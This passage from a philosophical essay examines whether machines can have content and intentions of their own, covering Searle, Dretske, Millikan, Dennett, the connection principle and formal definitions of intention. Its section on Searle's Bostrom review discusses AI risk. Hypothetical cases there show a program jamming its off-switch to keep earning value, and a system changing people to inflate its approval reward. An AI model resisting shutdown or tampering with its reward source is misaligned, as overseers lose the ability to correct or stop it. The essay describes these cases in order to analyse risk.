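The first program behaves like an overtrained rat, and the second shows the pattern of Adams and Dickinson's rats in an extreme form. The second would also meet the other criterion, because if it learned that the lever had come loose and no longer produced pellets, it would change 0.5 to 0 and stop pressing at once. Computer scientists have built formal definitions of intention on a similar idea, that an agent intends a result if it would have chosen differently had its choice not led to that result.

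If we say that either program presses in order to get pellets, we will say it of the second, which is also the one that keeps separate records of what pressing does and what a pellet is worth. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria assume that aiming at something requires this sort of knowledge, so they cannot prove it. But the habits of rats also suggest that it does, since pressing seems to lose its aim when knowledge of the result no longer guides it. The knowledge required is a minimal practical understanding, and neither the rats nor the programs need to know what the word "pellet" means.

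### What Searle would say about the second program

Searle would say that the second program understands nothing. We call one of its numbers the value of a pellet, but the program would run the same way if we called it the value of a squiggle. The man in the Chinese room could multiply 0.5 by −4, compare the answer with 1 and hand out the symbol for grooming without knowing that his calculations had anything to do with food. On this view, the program only behaves as if it had an aim.

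Neither of his reasons for attributing mental states to dogs would apply to the program. It is not made of material like ours, and we can explain everything it does by its arithmetic.

But the arithmetic can't settle whether the program intends anything, just as a full account of a woman's nerve cells doesn't show that she intended nothing when her arm went up. If neuroscientists found that a rat's brain does the same multiplication, few people would conclude that the rat had never wanted the pellets, and Searle wouldn't either. So the difference between the rat and the program has to come from what they are made of.

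But the material cannot explain why one rat presses in order to eat and another presses out of habit, since their brains are made of the same stuff. The rats differ in how their learning controls their behaviour, and the two programs differ in the same way. Searle can accept this too, by saying that a rat can have states about pellets only because of its brain's causal powers, and that the organisation of those states determines whether it acts on them. The devaluation test would then show which rats are aiming at pellets, given that rats can have states about pellets, but it could not show whether any of the program's numbers is about a pellet.

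## Whether a state can be about something its owner does not comprehend

If a state in a rat's brain can be about pellets and a number in a program cannot, something must account for the difference. Searle says that brains have the causal powers to produce such states, but he does not explain how those powers make a state about pellets rather than levers. The American philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Daniel Dennett tried to explain where content comes from. Their theories test the common-source reading because, if one of them is correct, a robot that met its conditions would have states with content.

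### A drinks machine in Panama

Dennett imagines a drinks machine that an American company built to accept quarters. When a coin of the right weight, size and metal drops in, the machine enters a certain state and accepts the coin. Its owners take that state to mean that a quarter has arrived, so if a metal slug produces it, they say the machine has made a mistake. He then imagines that a dealer in Panama installs the machine to accept quarter-balboas. Quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as US quarters because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine enters the same state for the same coins as before, but in Panama it makes a mistake when it accepts a US quarter.

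The state has derived intentionality, so what it means and when it is wrong depend on what people use the machine for. As-if intentionality involves no aboutness at all, so it is not a weaker form of derived intentionality. For example, a customer who says that the machine hates him does not give it any hatred by saying so.

Searle thinks people's thoughts are different. If a tourist takes a quarter-balboa for a quarter, she is wrong, even if everyone around her interprets her as thinking about balboas. Her belief has original intentionality. So a theory of original intentionality has to explain how a state can be mistaken when nobody has given it a purpose.

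The simplest causal theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it, cannot explain how a belief can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. Since a fox can cause her belief, the theory implies that the belief is about cats or small foxes, and that she is right.

### Content from learning

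Dretske began with indication. In his sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is sure to hold when the state occurs, as long as background circumstances are normal. Indication therefore can't be mistaken. For example, if a short circuit rings the doorbell, the ring does not indicate that someone is pressing the button. To allow for error, Dretske said that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, because a thing can fail to perform its function.

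He first looked for such functions in evolution. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We seem to have fooled them, but we could equally say that their magnets have the function of indicating the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly.

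Dretske's solution was learning. Suppose a rat has a brain state that occurs when a lamp is on, and pressing a lever produces food only while the lamp is on. As the rat learns this, the state begins to make it press the lever. Learning gave the state this role because the state indicates that the lamp is on, so indicating this is now its function. If a reflection later triggers the state, the rat is mistaken. Dretske added that if an animal can keep learning new ways to detect a thing, its states are about the thing itself rather than the stimuli that reveal it, because there is no fixed set of such stimuli for the states to be about.

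The rat need not know that it has this state, let alone what the state is about. Still, the state's connection with the lamp explains why the state makes the rat press, and Dretske thought that nothing similar is true of a calculator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Searle that adding machines do not add, and that we use them to add.

*Interpretational Semantics* sets a lower standard. It defines adding as being described by the plus function, so a calculator adds. This need not contradict Dretske, since a calculator could fit the function without having any state that is about numbers. In a recent preprint, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) argues that a program of fixed length knows arithmetic if it gives correct answers for numbers of any size, whereas a table of stored answers does not. Choi takes this to refute Searle's premise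 that syntax is insufficient for semantics, wherever we can specify which answers are correct. But Choi leaves the origin of intentionality to another paper, and without an account of it, here too the answers may be about numbers only for the people who specify which ones are correct.

Dretske did not extend his verdict on calculators to all machines. He told Dennett in a letter that we could create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the moment of its creation. So a trained machine could have it. Suppose we put two copies of the model-based program into robots with real levers. One learns by pressing its lever that a press produces a pellet half the time, while a programmer types 0.5 into the other. They would behave identically, but on Dretske's theory only the first would have a state about what pressing does, at least until the second had some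 experience of its own.

It is odd that what the number represents should depend on how it got there. Fodor objected that Dretske also needs a point at which learning ends, because a state still acquiring its function cannot be wrong, and that nothing marks this point. The theory also seems to deny content to perceptual states that an animal's innate mechanisms produce. Dretske later appears to have stopped requiring learning for all content, but he still required it for content that explains behaviour.

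### Content from selection

Millikan allows evolution to supply content as well. She treats a representation as a message between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. On Millikan's theory, the dance gets its content as follows:

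1. The bees that respond to the dance have the job of reaching nectar.
2. In the past, they managed this because dances matched the position of nectar according to a rule, which links the length and direction of the bee's run to the distance and direction of the nectar.
3. Natural selection preserved the bees' response to dances because of these successes.
4. So a dance is about nectar at the place that the rule assigns to it, and it is false if there is no nectar there.

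The bees don't need to understand any of this. If a farmer mows the clover while a bee is dancing, the dance is false, even though no bee knows what falsehood is.

This independence from what the animal understands can also be a problem. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a new brain state in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. Pietroski thinks the state is about red. On Millikan's theory it is about the absence of snorfs, which the kimu may never have thought of.

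Even if Millikan is right about the state, the kimu may not be climbing in order to escape. They would presumably go on climbing if the snorfs died out, and they would stop if the hill lost everything red, however safe it was. By the criteria that Heyes and Dickinson apply to rats, they are climbing to see red. So on a theory like Millikan's, what a state is about may differ from what its owner is trying to achieve.

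Millikan's theory could also cover trained machines. She counts learning as a form of selection and holds that new products can inherit functions from the mechanism that makes them. When an octopus changes its skin pattern to match a seabed no octopus has lain on before, the new pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus. In the same way, a state that training produces could have a function no engineer thought of.

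Like Dretske, Millikan has to say that history matters even when it leaves no trace. Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that comes into existence by accident. On Millikan's theory, Swampman would talk just like Davidson but have no beliefs. Many people find this incredible. Millikan replies that it may be natural to think Swampman has beliefs, but it is false, just as it would have been natural but false in 1700 to think there could be water that was not H2O.

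### Content from prediction

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and goals, whatever its history, if we can predict its behavior well by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot work out what its circuits will do, but she can predict that it will move its queen out of danger if she assumes that it wants to win and has noticed the threat. The computer does not have to understand anything for such predictions to work. If they work well enough for a trained machine, then on Dennett's view it has beliefs and goals too.

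Dennett also thinks that competence can come before comprehension. A newly hatched cuckoo looks round the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. The chick has a good reason to do this, because the eggs would hatch into rivals for food, but it does not know the reason. Natural selection favoured chicks that did this, and none of them had to know why. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension, and he regards our ability to represent our own reasons as a late product of evolution.

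The cuckoo chick's behaviour is good evidence that behaviour can serve a purpose the animal does not grasp, but much weaker evidence that the chick intends to get rid of its rivals. At most, the chick intends to push the egg. Dennett says we still have to find out how far the reason is the chick's own.

The main difficulty with Dennett's theory is its claim that if two interpretations of a person predict her equally well, there is no further fact about what she thinks. He treats her much as everyone treats the drinks machine. The tourist in Panama will find it hard to believe that there may be no fact about which coin she has in mind.

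### What thermostats believe

In his 1980 paper, Searle quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thinks the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He can object that all three theories explain only derived or as-if intentionality, and that if this were enough for a mind, thermostats would have minds too.

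Dretske can agree with him about thermostats. A thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature, but this is its function only because an engineer gave it that function. Theories like Millikan's are more vulnerable here. Burge objects that they attribute representations to plants and bacteria, where doing so explains nothing. Some defenders of these theories accept the attribution and argue that it does explain something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Schulte instead adds a requirement that Burge proposed. The system's senses must be able to register something as constant while the signals from it vary, as when we see a man as the same size while he walks away. A simple thermostat can't do this. Dennett accepts that thermostats have beliefs of a very minimal kind and sees no sharp line between them and us.

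Dennett uses a story to answer the charge that a machine's intentionality is only derived from its makers. Suppose you want to sleep until the 25th century, and you build a giant robot to carry your body and protect it. You will not be awake to steer, so the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and decide when to cooperate with other robots. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you. Searle would say that the robot's aims are only derived from yours. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes our bodies as survival machines for our genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived because you designed it for a purpose, then ours is derived too, because natural selection designed us.

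Searle can reply that natural selection does not interpret anything. The shopping list means something because people read it, while no one has to read a brain. This is a good reply, but nobody has to read the robot after you fall asleep either. It would head for high ground when the river rose, whatever its programmers had called its variables. A state can come from a designer without depending on the designer for what it is about now, just as a woman may get her love of music from her father and keep it after he dies. So Searle has to call the robot's states as-if rather than derived, and for that he needs a reason to think that they have no content at all.

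Searle's best-known reason for denying that a program can produce meaning is that the man in the Chinese room does not know what the symbols mean. Dennett objects that Searle confuses this claim with a different one, that a program cannot produce awareness of meaning. The objection is fair as applied to the thought experiment, because the man can report only what he is aware of.

Searle has a separate premise that formal symbols have only the meaning someone outside the system gives them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is true of the symbols in a logician's formal system, but a running computer is a physical system whose states have causes and effects. Dretske and Millikan look for content in causes and effects, so Searle cannot refute them by repeating that symbols alone mean nothing.

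It also doesn't help Searle much to insist that the symbols must mean something to the machine. *Machine understanding and the Chinese room* (2008) defines a symbol as meaningful to a subject when it stands in a certain relation to the subject's past and present states, which a machine could have without consciousness or full understanding. Searle later held that content requires at least potential consciousness, but the ignorance of Chinese on the part of the man in the room does not establish that.

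### Reports and goals

A machine whose states have content might still only keep records. A thermometer and the dial of a thermostat may both show 20, but the thermometer changes to match the room, while the thermostat changes the room to match its dial. The detective's list and the shopper's differ in the same way, except that the difference between the devices lies in how they are connected to the room and doesn't require anyone to be using them at the time.

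For Millikan, a sign is a report if its producer has to make it fit the world so that its consumer can do its work, and a goal if its consumer has to make the world fit the sign. Some simple signals are both reports and goals. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. He argues that the responses determine what the calls represent, since each call is true in the circumstances where the response would help the monkeys survive. "There is a leopard" and "Climb a tree" seem equally good translations of the first call. Anderson, in *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, discusses a theory that derives the content of representations in general from their evolved function of guiding action.

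The thermostat has a target in this sense, but that does not give it an intention. If someone disconnects the boiler, the thermostat will keep calling for heat all winter. It keeps no record of what its actions bring about, unlike the model-based program, which stops pressing the lever when it learns that the lever is broken. So even if Dennett is right that the thermostat has a belief about the temperature, we can deny that it switches on the boiler in order to warm the room. Searle's objection therefore has less force against a theory of machine intention than against a theory of content, because a theory can attribute beliefs liberally while setting strict conditions for having aims.

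### Müller's paradox

It is natural to assume that a system must first have states with content and can only then have intentions, since every intention is about something. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that symbols can acquire meaning only in a system that already wants or intends something. His argument is directed at the view that the mind is a digital computer:

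1. The computer's symbols either have meaning from the start or do not.
2. If they do, it cannot have acquired that meaning by computing with them, so the meaning is innate.
3. If they do not, the system starts with no states that are about anything, and so with no beliefs, desires or attention.
4. A symbol can acquire meaning only with the help of such states.
5. So the symbols in step 3 will never acquire meaning, and on either option, a mind with meaningful symbols must have been born with them.

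Step 4 rests on a problem with the causal theory of reference. People's uses of the word "gold" are causally connected to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Putnam, who had helped to develop the theory, later argued that the speaker's desire to refer to the metal has to pick out the relevant connection. Müller thinks that Searle therefore conceded too much in his own thought experiment, because the man in the room wants to learn Chinese and knows that it is a language. Müller suggests that desire is what computers lack, since a computer that only manipulates symbols wants nothing and so will not acquire meaning even if it could.

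But a desire to refer to gold is already about gold. If it got its content from an earlier desire, we can ask the same question about that one, and so on without end. If it did not, some content does not come from a desire to refer. Müller can say that this content is innate, but then evolution must have produced it without any desire to refer being involved. Millikan's theory explains how that could happen.

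Putnam's argument is also about words, which speakers use to refer, whereas nobody uses the state in the rat's brain to refer to the lamp. The power station helps cause that state too, but on Dretske's account learning singles out the lamp, because pressing was rewarded only when the lamp was on. Selection and learning do not always single out one thing. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies and usually food, and philosophers still disagree about which of these its visual state is about. Müller is right that something has to determine the answer, but a desire could do so only if it was already about one of them and not the others.

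Step 4 looks weakest when we consider how programs learn. The program at the lever learns what pressing does without first wanting to know. Müller accepts that advanced AI systems, and perhaps simpler animals, do impressive things without the meaningful symbols people have. If so, a system that wants nothing could still go through the kind of training Dretske regards as a source of content.

Müller's argument does point to one thing this training needs, a difference between success and failure. Learning connects the rat's lamp state to pressing because the rat is hungry and pressing brings food. If no result were better than any other, nothing would lead learning to recruit one state rather than another. Hunger can provide this difference before the rat has any idea of levers or lamps, so it is less than the intention to refer that Müller requires. But its role in learning means that a state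 may come to be about the lamp by helping the rat get what it wants, in which case neither content nor aiming has to come first. In the program, the reward takes the place of hunger, and an engineer could quickly change it so that the program learned not to press the lever.

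## Whether an unconscious system can have a motive of its own

A hungry rat presumably feels its hunger, while the program at the lever has only a reward that an engineer set. Searle made little of this difference in 1980, when he was arguing about understanding, but he later made consciousness central to his case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Chalmers noted in 1996 that Searle had first directed his argument against machine intentionality, but that the real issue in his later work was consciousness, which Searle thinks intentionality requires.

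After the change, Searle could expand the common-source explanation by saying that the robot's symbols have no content because nothing in the robot is conscious or could become so. He could also answer Dennett's charge that he confuses meaning with awareness of meaning. If meaning requires at least the possibility of awareness, Dennett can't separate the two so easily.

### The connection principle

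Cognitive scientists often explain people's abilities by unconscious mental rules that nobody could become aware of. Some linguists, for example, think that English speakers use such rules of grammar whenever they talk. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) argued that there are no such mental states. His connection principle says that a state can be about something in its own right only if it is accessible to consciousness, at least in principle.

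The argument depends on what Searle calls aspectual shape. People always think of a thing in one way and not in others. Water is H2O, but a thirsty man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, just as Oedipus could want to strike the man on the road without wanting to strike his father. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, fills in some reasoning that Searle left unstated. In outline, the argument is this:

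1. A state that has intentionality of its own always presents its object under some aspect.
2. No description of behaviour or of brain cells fully captures an aspect.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing is there except brain cells and their activity.
4. The unconscious state must still have an aspect, or it would not be about anything. So it must get its aspect from its relation to something else.
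5. Only a conscious thought that the state could give rise to can supply the aspect.
6. So an unconscious state has content only if it could give rise to a conscious thought.

The principle allows for ordinary unconscious beliefs. A woman who is asleep still believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because something in her brain could produce the conscious thought. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), compares this to a bottle of poison, which is poison even when it isn't poisoning anyone.

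Searle allows unconscious intentions too. Suppose a hypnotist tells a man to crawl around on the floor after the trance ends. The man does so, and explains that he may have lost his watch there. Searle thinks the man unconsciously intends to crawl because the hypnotist told him to. But when we say that the medulla, a part of the brainstem, keeps us breathing because it wants to keep us alive, Searle thinks we are only speaking as if it wanted something.

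### A zombie that looks for water

On this principle, a creature that could never be conscious, which philosophers call a zombie, has no beliefs or desires, however it behaves. Searle imagines we build one to look for water, and asks what could make it true that it is looking for water and not for H2O. We could program it to say that it wants water but doesn't want any H2O. But then we would have to ask what makes it true that it means water by "water".

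Searle borrows an argument from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that everything a person says and does fits more than one interpretation of her words. A word we translate as "rabbit" might instead mean "stage in the life history of a rabbit", and no behaviour would decide between them. Searle thinks our words have definite meanings because we are conscious. On his view, nothing settles what the zombie means, so it doesn't want water under any aspect, and therefore doesn't want water at all.

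But a zombie has internal states as well as behaviour. It might register the same liquid in two ways, with separate records for "water" and "H2O", and walk past a bottle labelled "H2O" until someone tells it that this is water. Having two records does not explain why either is about a liquid. Dretske and Millikan try to explain that from the history of such records, and Quine's argument about behaviour does not rule out their explanations.

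Searle could fairly say that their theories sometimes don't settle what a state is about, as with the frog whose visual state may be about flies or about food. But he moves from claiming that nothing settles exactly how the zombie represents water to claiming that it represents nothing. If the zombie digs through sand to reach water and never digs through water to reach sand, it seems to be after water rather than sand, even if we can't say under which aspect it represents the water.

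### Why would content need consciousness?

Ludwig accepts the connection principle but thinks that this argument doesn't establish it. To get to step 4, Searle has to say that the sleeping woman's brain activity is not enough to give her belief an aspect. Ludwig asks what "not enough" means:

- Searle may mean only that no description of her brain cells logically implies the aspect. But then the cells could still produce it, and there is no need to look for a conscious thought that would supply it.
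- He may mean that brain activity never produces an aspect. But then it could not produce one in conscious thoughts either, and Searle himself holds that facts about the brain are always sufficient to cause facts about the mind.
- He may mean that only the brain activity behind unconscious states fails to produce one. But that is what he set out to prove.

The same difficulty arises for machines. If Searle said that circuits cannot give a state an aspect because no description of circuits mentions aspects, he would rule out brains as well. So he has to rely on his older claim that brains have causal powers a programmed machine lacks, and the connection principle does not support that claim.

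In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore complain that Searle doesn't explain why intentionality should depend on consciousness. They also doubt that every unconscious mental state could have been conscious. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can guess its first letter and number of syllables better than chance, so some memory of the word must already be affecting what you say. On one common theory, each word has a mental record that becomes conscious when its excitation passes a threshold, and a record has very different effects below the threshold than above it. If a mental state's effects partly determine which state it is, a new state with the same content might replace the unconscious one when it becomes conscious.

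Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical. They also find it plausible, at least at first sight, that any creature with beliefs and desires must be capable of consciousness. The unconscious states that psychologists talk about belong to people, who are conscious much of the time. So one can reject Searle's principle about people's unconscious rules and still agree with him about a robot.

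The American philosopher Terry Horgan holds a related view, that genuine intentionality requires states with a felt character. His view suggests a reason for the connection that Fodor and Lepore find missing. If the way water looks to a thirsty woman is a way of being aware of water, we don't need a further principle to link her experience with its content. The view is harder to apply to a belief like Bill's, that the budget deficit is bad, because it isn't obvious that this belief feels like anything, or that it feels different from a belief that inflation is bad.

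González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, asks why Searle should call unconscious states mental if they consist only of brain activity that could cause conscious thoughts. A seed can produce a tree, but it would be bizarre to call the seed an unconscious tree. Searle answers that when we talk about unconscious mental states, we are only talking about what the brain can cause.

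On Searle's account, the hypnotised man's intention as he crawls across the floor consists of brain activity that could produce a conscious thought but isn't producing one. The activity counts as an intention because it could produce that thought, even if it never does. But it would move his arms and legs in the same way if something permanently prevented it from becoming conscious. So even on this account, what makes a state a real intention can differ from what enables it to cause behaviour.

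### Searle's review of "Superintelligence"

In October 2014 Searle applied his view to the dangers of AI in a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. Bostrom warns in the book that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Searle replied that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that the prospect of their rising up and killing us by themselves was therefore "not a real danger".

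Searle made the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess and that a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, so in his view it did not literally play chess.

Searle anticipated the objection that suitable behaviour is enough, and agreed that for many purposes it is. If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, nobody needs to care whether it is conscious. But he wrote that if we are worried about a superintelligence with malicious motives, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and that without consciousness it cannot be.

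He could easily imagine unconscious robots that a conscious mind had programmed to kill every human they recognised. But he thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires.

He therefore considered machines that do what a murderous programmer wants and machines that have murderous desires of their own. The snow-clearing robot is neither kind, though it smashes towers by mistake.

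Searle claims that an unconscious machine has no real motives, and infers that it will not destroy us unless somebody wants it to. The second claim follows from the first only if a machine needs a motive, either its own or a programmer's, to do that much harm.

### Harm without malice

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) replied briefly to the review in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. He quotes Searle's remark that what matters are "the inner mental processes, not the external behavior", and says that Searle has this backwards. The quotation is a little unfair, because Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and someone who wants to reproduce a mind should care about its inner processes. But Hibbard is right that how dangerous a machine is depends on what it does.

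One danger he mentions is that a computer may alter the source of approval for its actions. If engineers reward a program when people say they are satisfied, it might improve its service, or it might find ways to change people so they are satisfied with less. Either would earn the reward, and the program could change people without disliking them.

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a longer reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It also answers the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that AI would be a tool and not a threat, because nobody could build an intentionally evil machine for centuries. According to MIRI, Bostrom is worried about a machine that is very good at predicting the results of possible actions and takes whichever action ranks highest by some standard. He is not worried that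 machines will come to hate us. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence whose final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself.

MIRI quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who says the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. He argues, in part, that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. People may care about one of those variables. For example, a program might divide 100 units of power between making chemicals and filtering the waste that flows into a river, so that *n* = 2. If it is scored only on chemical output, then *k* = 1, and it will give all 100 units to production and none to the filter, whether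 or not it is conscious.

Russell also says that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence, because it has to exist to succeed at its task. Searle would object to the word "prefer", but we can describe the same thing without it. Take the model-based program at the lever, for which a press is worth 5 on average. Suppose a new version looks ten turns ahead and adds up the value it can expect. According to its model, a technician will switch it off after this turn unless something jams the switch. It compares two plans:

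| Plan | Value this turn | Value of the next nine turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the lever | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Jam the switch, then press | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The program jams the switch, though it neither fears being off nor resents the technician. If its engineer had attached a penalty of 50 to jamming the switch, the total for that plan would have been −5, and the program would have pressed the lever and let the technician turn it off. To know whether the technician can turn it off, we need to know how it ranks its plans, and finding out that it lacks a real motive would not help us.

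Unconscious programs have already done damage that nobody wanted. In 2012, according to MIRI, defective code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm 440 million dollars. Searle's distinction between simulating and duplicating counts against calling this a mere simulation of trading. In his example, quoted in The Hedgehog Review (2014), an artificial heart really pumps blood, while a computer model of a heart does not. Knight Capital's program likewise really bought and sold shares, though it may have only simulated a trader's thoughts.

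Searle's 1990 article contains a way to describe such cases. He proposed that we stop explaining behaviour by mental rules that no one could become conscious of, and instead look for a physical mechanism that causes the behaviour and a function that the behaviour serves. He compared this with the way evolutionary biology replaced older explanations that gave purposes to nature. We can explain the jammed switch in the same way. A circuit compares two totals and sends a signal to an arm, without any mental state. If Searle thinks that mechanisms without minds can produce complicated and useful behaviour, he has no reason to think that such behaviour can't also be disastrous.

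One can therefore agree with Searle about minds and still worry about what digital systems can do. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book *The 4th Revolution* Searle covered in the same review, says in a letter to The New York Review of Books that these systems cannot think or know, and calls them "no cleverer than a toaster". But he thinks the pressing problem is what our surroundings increasingly enable them to achieve. Searle's published reply discusses whether reality consists of information and does not address this point.

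Bostrom disagrees with Searle about minds, but his argument in *Superintelligence* doesn't depend on it. In a footnote that MIRI quotes, he says that a machine could have "true intentionality" but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI points out that Searle never mentions the footnote.

Years later, Forumite (2022) raised the dispute again in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Forumite asked whether, if Searle was right, many people were wasting their time on AI in effective altruism, the movement to find the best ways of doing good. One commenter first answered that Searle's arguments had little to do with making AI safe, then looked up the review and found that Searle had anticipated this objection. The commenter still did not see how Searle's comparison of a spell-checking program with a human mind could show that no computer would ever have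 psychological states, let alone that none could have "motivation" in the sense Bostrom needs. Motivation in that sense requires only that the system reliably picks actions that lead to certain results.

### Whether planning itself needs consciousness

These replies do not show that Bostrom is right, because his argument also assumes that people can build something like Deep Blue that works on the physical world as well as on a chessboard. It assumes too that such a machine would still work if its goals contained an error. Knight Capital's program lost a great deal of money, but it did not make plans to keep trading. My example of the switch would be a poor guide to real machines if their models of the world never included the switch.

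The best defence of Searle's inference would be that planning at this level requires consciousness, so an unconscious machine would be too limited to be the danger Bostrom describes. MIRI concedes that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. But Searle would need evidence that unconscious machines can't plan this well, and his arguments are about their inability to mean anything. He readily grants that they can fly aeroplanes and win at chess. The defence would also be only partly reassuring, because if engineers did build a machine that could plan this well, it would be conscious, and Searle would lose his reason for denying that it has motives.

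### Blame and moral standing

It may still matter a great deal whether a machine has motives of its own. If Searle is right and a robot smashes a tower, we can no more blame the robot than a landslide, and words such as "malice" and "betrayal" would not literally apply to it. We can ask only whether its makers were careless or whether someone used it as a weapon.

Even if Searle is wrong and the robot did intend to smash the tower, the robot might not be to blame. Like Breyer's lion, it could have a real aim without any moral understanding of what it was doing. So a real motive may be necessary for blame, but it isn't sufficient. The makers would still have to answer for their own part.

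Whether an AI system has moral standing, so that we could wrong it, is a separate question. MIRI compares such a system to a bear. We can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, and we would probably take the same precautions either way, but whether it is conscious affects how we ought to treat it. If an AI system turned out to be conscious, we would have to take its well-being into account.

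If the connection principle is true, any machine with a real desire is at least capable of conscious thought, so we could not credit a machine with motives of its own while dismissing the possibility that it has experiences. If the principle is false, a machine might really want to stay on yet feel nothing when a technician turns it off, and it is unclear whether this would harm it.

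## Formal definitions of intention for artificial agents

After an accident with a robot, investigators may want to know whether the robot aimed at the harm or only caused it while pursuing something else. They cannot easily wait for philosophers to agree on whether the robot understands anything. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to define intention in terms of an agent's options, expectations and values. They have not agreed on a definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt "the road to hell" in a standard book on multi-agent systems.

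One group of definitions is based on the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did.

### A door and an alarm

Suppose an agent can press a lever or do nothing. Pressing costs 1. It opens a door, which is worth 10 to the agent, and sounds an alarm, which is worth 0. Doing nothing yields 0, so the agent presses and gets 9. To find out what it was aiming at, we work out what it would get if one or both results were going to happen whatever it did:

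| Guaranteed anyway | Pressing | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 0 |
| The door opens | 9 | 10 |
| The alarm sounds | 9 | 0 |
| Both | 9 | 10 |

The agent pressed the lever in order to open the door, because it would have done better to leave the lever alone if the door had been guaranteed to open anyway. The alarm was only a side effect, even though the agent knew it would sound, because the agent would still have done better to press the lever if the alarm had been guaranteed to sound anyway.

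The experiment in which some rats got for free the food they were pressing for used much the same test.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) formalized this idea in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by the situations it considers possible, the probability it gives to each, and the value it places on each way things could turn out. A situation consists of equations that specify what causes what, and the facts treated as given.

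An agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of variables *O* if some set *O′*, which contains *O* and possibly other variables, meets two conditions:

1. Σ Pr(*s*) · u(*w*(*a*, *s*)) ≤ max Σ Pr(*s*) · u(*w*(*a′*, *O′* as under *a*, *s*))
2. No smaller set within *O′* meets condition 1.

The symbols mean the following:

- *s* is a situation the agent considers possible, Pr(*s*) is the probability it gives to that situation, and Σ adds up the results for all such situations.
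- *w*(*a*, *s*) is the way things turn out if the agent does *a* in situation *s*, and u is the value the agent places on it. The left side is therefore the expected value of *a*.
- *a′* is an alternative action. On the right side, the agent does *a′*, but every variable in *O′* still takes the value that *a* would have given it.
- "max" picks the best alternative from a reference set, REF(*a*), which contains the actions we want to compare with *a*.

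In the lever example there is only one situation, *a* is pressing, and the only alternative is doing nothing. If *O′* contains just the door, condition 1 becomes 9 ≤ 10, which is true. If *O′* contains just the alarm, condition 1 becomes 9 ≤ 0, which is false. If *O′* contains both, condition 1 holds but condition 2 fails, because the door alone satisfies condition 1. Without condition 2, we could make any side effect count as intended by adding it to the set.

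The definition includes the larger set *O′* to cover agents who have several reasons for acting. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb and gains 50 if Rufus dies and another 50 if Sibella dies. If either were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both.

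Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on the reference set, the alternatives with which an action is compared. Suppose a philanthropist can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme costs him 1, so he chooses the first, which gives him 8 rather than 6. He would switch to the second programme if the five schools were guaranteed, because it would then give him 9, but he would not switch if the four clinics were guaranteed. So if we compare his choice with every alternative, he counts as intending only the schools. If we compare it only with doing nothing, he counts as intending both, which is surely right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the person applying the definition choose the reference set, and they admit that people may disagree about the choice.

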